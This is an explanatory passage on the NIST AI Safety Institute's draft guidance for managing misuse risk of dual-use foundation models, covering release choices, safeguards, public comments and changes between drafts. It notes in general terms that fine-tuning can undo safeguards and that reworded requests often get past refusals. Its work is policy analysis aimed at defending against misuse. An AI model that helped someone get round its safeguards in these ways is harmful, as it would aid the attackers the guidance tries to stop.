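Objective 5 is to make sure the risk is under control before deployment. Practice 5.1 is to assess how each form of release would change that risk. A hosted service gives the developer the most control. Letting customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) makes it harder to stop them from undoing its safeguards. Releasing the weights severely limits monitoring, and the developer can no longer withdraw the model or prevent people from changing it.

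A developer therefore has to judge the risk before it releases a model's weights, when it knows least about how people will use the model. The institute wants developers to weigh that risk against the benefits for innovation and research, including safety research, but does not advise against release.

Practice 5.2 is to use safeguards in proportion to the risk and to have reliable evidence that they work before depending on them. The draft's Appendix B lists five kinds of safeguards. The last column below applies the institute's points about released weights to each kind.

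| Safeguard | Examples | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the training | Filter dangerous material out of the data; train the model to refuse harmful requests | Users may be able to reverse it with further training |
| Detect and block misuse | Automated filters, human review, limits on offending accounts | Users can run the model without the filters |
| Limit access to capabilities | Start with a small audience; restrict risky features; withdraw the model if necessary | The developer cannot take copies back |
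| Limit access to the weights | Keep the weights private; restrict fine-tuning and staff access | Too late |
| Stop development | Change the plan, or do not build the model | Too late for this model |

Most of the list is still current. In August 2026, GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* identified five practices in use: filtering training data, further training after the main run, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before deployment. The first four are in Appendix B, and objective 4 covers evaluation.

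Practice 5.3 is to deploy a model only when the risk is within the developer's tolerance. If the risk is too high, the developer can change, delay or cancel the deployment plan. The institute also suggests a margin of safety, because attackers will keep learning how to misuse the model after its release. The margin should be wider for risks that are more severe or less certain.

For the company, hosted access adds 0.3 points of risk from customers who get past the safeguards and another 0.3 from theft (5% of 6). The total of 0.6 is within the 1-point limit. Releasing the weights would add the full 6 points. The company chooses the hosted service and doesn't offer fine-tuning.

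A second developer with the same estimates could follow practice 5.3 just as closely, but decide that the benefits to security researchers justify a limit of 10 points and release the weights.

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not revoke access after release. It therefore trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. Its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions fell short of OpenAI's own threshold for "High" capability. OpenAI also found that at least one existing open model nearly matched the altered version on most of the biology tests.

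These steps are much like practices 4.1 and 1.2, although the limit was on capability rather than risk. Outside experts commented on the testing method, but OpenAI wrote the thresholds and judged the results.

### After deployment

Objective 6 is to watch for misuse and respond to it. Practice 6.1 is to monitor the places where people use the model while protecting their privacy, for example by having software flag suspicious requests before a person reviews any. Practice 6.2 is to have a process for responding to incidents, which the institute suggests rehearsing in drills.

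Some months after launch, the company's software flags a group of accounts matching the gang's profile. The company suspends them and tightens its filters. If it had released the weights, it could still have looked for signs of misuse elsewhere, but it could have applied what it learned only to later models and releases. NIST's *Request for Comments on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024) asked the public how the guidance could better reflect such differences between forms of release.

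The other three practices encourage people to report problems. Practice 6.3 protects employees who do so. Practice 6.4 gives outside researchers a safe harbor in which the developer promises not to sue them or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its disclosure policy. Without that promise, a researcher who tests the hosted model's safeguards could lose access for breaking the terms of service. Practice 6.5 adds the bounties.

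Objective 7 is transparency. Under practice 7.1, the developer publishes regular reports on its tests, safeguards, training data and internal decision-making, leaving out details that would endanger the public or defeat the safeguards. NIST asked for advice on how documentation could be useful without exposing trade secrets. Practice 7.3 is to report confirmed cases of misuse to outside parties such as AI incident databases.

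Practice 7.2 comes closest to giving outsiders a say. The developer regularly shares its risk management records with people who are independent of the project and free to hold it to account, for instance by making its failings public. But the developer chooses these people, and they can't stop a deployment. If a university group received the records and thought the company's 5% estimate of the chance of theft was far too low, it could publish its objection, but the company could still keep the service running.

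## Public comments, the second draft and the change of administration

More than 70 experts from companies, universities and civil society groups commented on the July 2024 misuse draft, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The AI Safety Institute released a second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The new draft has 58 pages before the endnotes, including 33 pages of new appendices on measuring and managing three particular kinds of risk. Its advice to developers on measuring a model's dangers is much better, but its recommendations for what to do after getting the results are less demanding in several places.

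### What the critics asked for

SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, thought the practices were ahead of the science. The first draft began with a list of the difficulties of measuring misuse risk, and SIIA wanted every practice to take those difficulties into account. It also wanted the institute to label a practice "aspirational" if no technical guidance existed for it.

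The institute did not adopt the label, but it added cautions. In a footnote to the second draft, it concedes that some objectives may not be achievable yet, in which case the practices may only help developers make progress toward them. Yet the second draft also changes the definition of an objective from "an aspirational outcome" to "a target outcome". The new appendices provide some of the technical guidance that SIIA wanted, but they cover only chemical, biological and cyber misuse, not sexual imagery of children.

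SIIA also feared that voluntary advice would become law, because Colorado had already drawn on NIST guidance in its AI statute. The institute added the word "voluntary" to the guidance's opening sentence, but that would not stop a legislature from copying the practices into law.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, asked for more on robust safeguards and on elicitation, which means getting the best performance a model is capable of. Without good elicitation, a dangerous model can look safe because the testers set it up badly. In a related request, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) asked that developers assess what a model can do with outside tools as well as on its own.

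The second draft is clearly stronger on testing. The first called for systems "reasonably optimized" for the test, while the second recommends that developers maximize performance by adjusting prompts, adding software around the model or training it further. It also recommends testing during training, after training and once the model is part of a product. The institute warns that safeguards are often brittle, because a model that refuses a harmful request will often comply if someone rewords the request.

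IAPS wanted the institute to reorder the objectives to follow a model's life cycle, from assessment before training to analysis after an incident. The Center for AI Policy also asked for clearer timing in its *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body set up by leading AI developers, wanted guidance on misuse to be consistent from development through deployment. The institute kept its seven objectives in the same order but added a diagram matching them to stages of development. It also rearranged Objective 1 so that developers forecast a model's capabilities before drawing up threat profiles. IAPS had proposed separate objectives for collecting information about misuse and responding to it, but the institute kept both in one objective.

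The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) requested a mechanism for reporting incidents after deployment. The first draft already recommended sending confirmed cases to incident databases, and the second adds other model developers as recipients. The center also requested advice on systems of many AI agents, where misuse of one could spread to the rest. The institute discusses agents that carry out long cyberattacks but gives no advice on misuse spreading between agents.

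The Center for AI Policy asked for future guidance on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, and so did MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The second draft still covers only misuse.

### Marginal risk, open models and the supply chain

SIIA also complained that the first draft treated very different models alike. It thought that Objective 5, which calls for developers to widen access only when the risk is under control, would be extremely difficult for any developer to meet and perhaps impossible for one that publishes its weights. The Mercatus Center at George Mason University, in a comment apparently about the same draft, described open-source AI as "consistently ignored and implicitly disfavored". Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, supported the guidelines overall but did not want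 them to discourage open release without evidence of marginal risk.

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, such as the 8 percentage points the new model added to the criminal gang's 10% chance in the earlier example. The first draft already asked developers to compare a model with other tools when assessing a threat. In the second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute uses the term and applies the whole document to marginal risk.

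This helps open developers most when good open models already exist. If the gang can download a model nearly as capable as the new one, releasing the new one adds little danger, however capable it is. The comparison's weakness is that the baseline rises with every release. If three models in turn each added 4 percentage points to the gang's chance of success, a limit of 5 points per model would allow all three, and the chance would rise from 10% to 22%. The institute tells developers to include existing models in the baseline and to update their estimates, but it does not suggest a limit on the total increase.

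The second draft also suggests that developers of open models keep a channel open for reports of misuse and work with hosting sites to deal with altered versions made for harmful purposes. They could offer a model as a hosted service to learn about its effects before publishing the weights. The AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open AI, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations, but does not specify which.

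SIIA and Stanford HAI had also asked for guidance for organizations other than the original developer. The institute responded with a section on eight groups:

- Compute providers, such as cloud companies, can help protect model weights.
- Model hosting platforms can set terms of service and watch for misuse.
- Businesses that adapt or deploy models can add safeguards suited to their own products.
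- App stores and other distribution platforms can do the same for finished applications.
- Outside evaluators and auditors can check developers' work and help set standards for it.
- Academic researchers can develop better tests and safeguards.
- Government agencies can study secret threats and enforce the law.
- Users and the public can report misuse and flaws.

This makes the guidance broader but not much more demanding. Most of the advice describes what each group "can" do, and unlike developers, none of these groups has its own list of practices and records.

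### The new appendices

Appendix C classifies tests by their setting, how testers grade them, how much a person helps the model, what conclusions the results support, and how closely the test resembles real misuse. For the last of these, the institute describes five relationships:

1. The test closely matches the misuse, as in an authorized attempt to break into a real computer system.
2. It is a safe substitute that needs the same skills, such as making a harmless biological agent that resembles a dangerous one.
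3. It is one step of the misuse, such as a particularly hard laboratory procedure.
4. It needs similar skills. For example, testers might study how useful a model is in ordinary laboratory work.
5. It is much easier than the misuse, such as finding security flaws in short pieces of code.

The fifth kind is the cheap first test that the July draft had suggested. The institute warns in Appendix D that such tests often have limited use in biology, because the best models matched human experts on many of them by January 2025. A developer that wants to rule out danger therefore has to use tests higher on the list, which cost more and carry more risk.

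Appendix D covers chemical and biological misuse. It divides an attacker's obstacles into technical ones, such as a lack of laboratory skill; operational ones, such as difficulty getting equipment and materials; and motivational ones, such as fear of being caught. Removing one obstacle may leave the attacker stuck at another. The institute recommends working with government agencies, which may have information about real attackers that a company cannot get.

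The best evidence usually comes from uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without a model's help. The institute wants researchers to recruit enough participants to rule out a worrying effect and to pay special attention to the most successful ones, since a few highly capable users may be dangerous even if average performance barely changes. These standards are demanding, and even the eight-week laboratory study from 2026 was too small to fully meet the first.

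The appendix also suggests that developers decide who can use a capability by weighing its benefits against its harms. Help with reviewing scientific literature might require only an identity check and monitoring. Help with laboratory work might also require proof that the user belongs to a recognized institution. Advice on spreading a dangerous agent has very few legitimate uses, so developers might deny it to almost everyone.

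Appendix E, on cyber misuse, contains the only worked calculation in the draft. Cyberattacks are common, so the institute suggests starting from the harm that a type of attack already causes and estimating how much a model would increase it. A model might let attackers do more in the same time (automation), make each attack more likely to succeed (attainment), or let more people attack (accessibility).

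In the example, one task takes 20% of an attacker's time. If a model does that task, each attack takes 80% as long, and the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If harm rises in proportion, the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline. For a type of attack that costs victims $2 billion a year (an invented figure), that would be another $500 million a year.

The institute warns that the real effect may be smaller, because the extra targets may be harder to break into than the first ones, or larger, because cheaper attacks may attract new attackers. For rare disasters it suggests a different formula, the impact multiplied by the increase in likelihood. The first draft told developers to assess impact without showing them how to quantify it. Even this rough method is an improvement, and it lets outsiders see which assumption they disagree with.

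Filtering requests is especially hard in cybersecurity because an attacker's request can look just like a defender's. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in a program may want to fix them or exploit them. One option in the appendix is to give verified defenders access first so they can repair software before attackers get the same model. The institute cautions that repairs are often slow and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

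### Where the second draft asks for less

Comparing the two texts shows several changes that NIST's announcement of the second draft does not mention.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set a level of risk that the developer considers unacceptable | Match safeguards to the capabilities the developer expects |
| Theft | Before building a more dangerous model, compare the risk, including the chance of theft, with the developer's tolerance | Assess whether theft would matter; if so, estimate the risk and protect the model |
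| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are independent of the developer | Consider independence as one factor in choosing a team |
| Deployment | If the risk is too high, change, delay or cancel the deployment | Change or delay it |
| Last resort | Possibly do not develop the model at all | Possibly delay development |
| Sharing records | Choose independent recipients who can hold the developer to account | Share with other developers and companies, as appropriate |

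The change to planning matters most. Under the first draft, a developer wrote down a limit and could compare its test results with it. Under the second, the developer identifies the safeguards a dangerous capability would require and gives evidence that they are adequate. The company in the earlier example would no longer need its 1-point limit. It might instead decide that any model able to break into a business network needs monitoring and must stay on the company's servers.

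There is a case for this approach. Koessler and colleagues had also advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, but with risk thresholds helping to set those capability thresholds. Without a limit on risk, a developer can judge safeguards "adequate" by whatever standard it thinks is reasonable after seeing the results. The second draft still mentions an organization's risk tolerance, but no longer includes a practice for setting it.

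The Center for AI Policy had praised the risk thresholds in the first draft, and MIRI had wanted them to be quantitative, with review by third parties. The institute instead moved away from thresholds. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) makes five requests. The first is for companies to decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it, which makes it harder to change the limit to fit the result.

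The second draft changes the advice on theft less than it appears to. It adds "if necessary" to the heading of Objective 3, but the U.S. AI Safety Institute's first draft had already limited theft protection to cases "where doing so is necessary". A developer has little reason to guard a model's weights after publishing them. The second draft still advises against developing a model that relies on secrecy until the risk of theft is low enough, and calls for adjusting or halting development if that risk rises. It drops the separate practice of combining a model's expected capabilities with its chance of theft and comparing the result with a limit.

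The second draft lists independence as one of several qualities to consider in a red team, alongside expertise, diversity of perspectives and freedom from conflicting incentives. Developers can therefore cite expertise as a reason to use their own staff, who may know the model better than any outsider but whose employer wants to release it. The first draft said that a developer should not conclude an attack was unlikely until a well-resourced red team had tried and failed. The second asks the developer to evaluate whether such a team can succeed.

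A change that has had less attention is that the second draft no longer has developers share their records with independent recipients, which was the first draft's main check by outsiders. A university group that would have thought a company's estimate of theft risk far too low might never see the estimate. Developers would still publish transparency reports, but they would decide what to include. The Center for AI Policy asked the institute to clarify which records developers should share beyond those reports.

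A few additions in the second draft make developers' claims easier to check. The draft recommends that developers keep a comparison of earlier risk predictions with what happened after similar models came out, which would show whether a company had repeatedly underestimated misuse. It also recommends that they record any mistakes they find in their own disclosures, although the institute suggests this record for internal use.

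For the second draft, the center also requested a promise not to retaliate against employees who raise concerns, reports of security breaches as well as confirmed misuse, and examples of deployment options at different levels of openness. In its *Response to RFI on NIST AISI’s Draft Document* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium supported the new version but asked for more work on specialized tools for designing chemicals and biological material. Appendix D leaves these tools out, although the institute acknowledges that they could be an important source of risk.

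### After the revocation

The second comment period ran until March 15, 2025, almost eight weeks into the new administration. Revoking Executive Order 14110 did not automatically cancel the draft. The institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act and Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which required it to issue guidance on testing dual-use models and managing their risks. But on January 23, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, ordering officials to review actions taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

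In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation and directed the center to focus on innovation, national security and international competition. It was to serve as industry's main government contact for AI testing, evaluate American and foreign systems, and oppose burdensome foreign rules on American technology. Its tests were to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

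Much of the misuse draft would fit that mission, especially the appendices on those same risks. The recommendations about accountability to outsiders and limits on deployment fit less well, though the institute had weakened them before Trump took office. The center's name changed again in 2026, to CAISSI.

NIST has left the fate of AI 800-1 unclear. The second public draft is the latest version identified in its announcement of that draft, which invites comments by the March 2025 deadline and has no notice of a final version or a withdrawal. But NIST last updated the announcement on February 4, 2025, so it is poor evidence of any later decision.

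Later work covers parts of the same subject. A 2026 draft, NIST AI 800-2, is about benchmark tests, in which a model attempts a fixed set of tasks. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* welcomes its advice on designing and interpreting tests of AI agents. A voluntary testing framework followed in August 2026. A draft released in November is about measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks, which is what uplift studies are meant to measure.

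All three concern measurement, which was only one of the seven objectives in AI 800-1. Developers can use a benchmark score or an uplift study to estimate how much a model might help an attacker. They still have to decide how much help is too much, which the first misuse draft recommended doing in advance.
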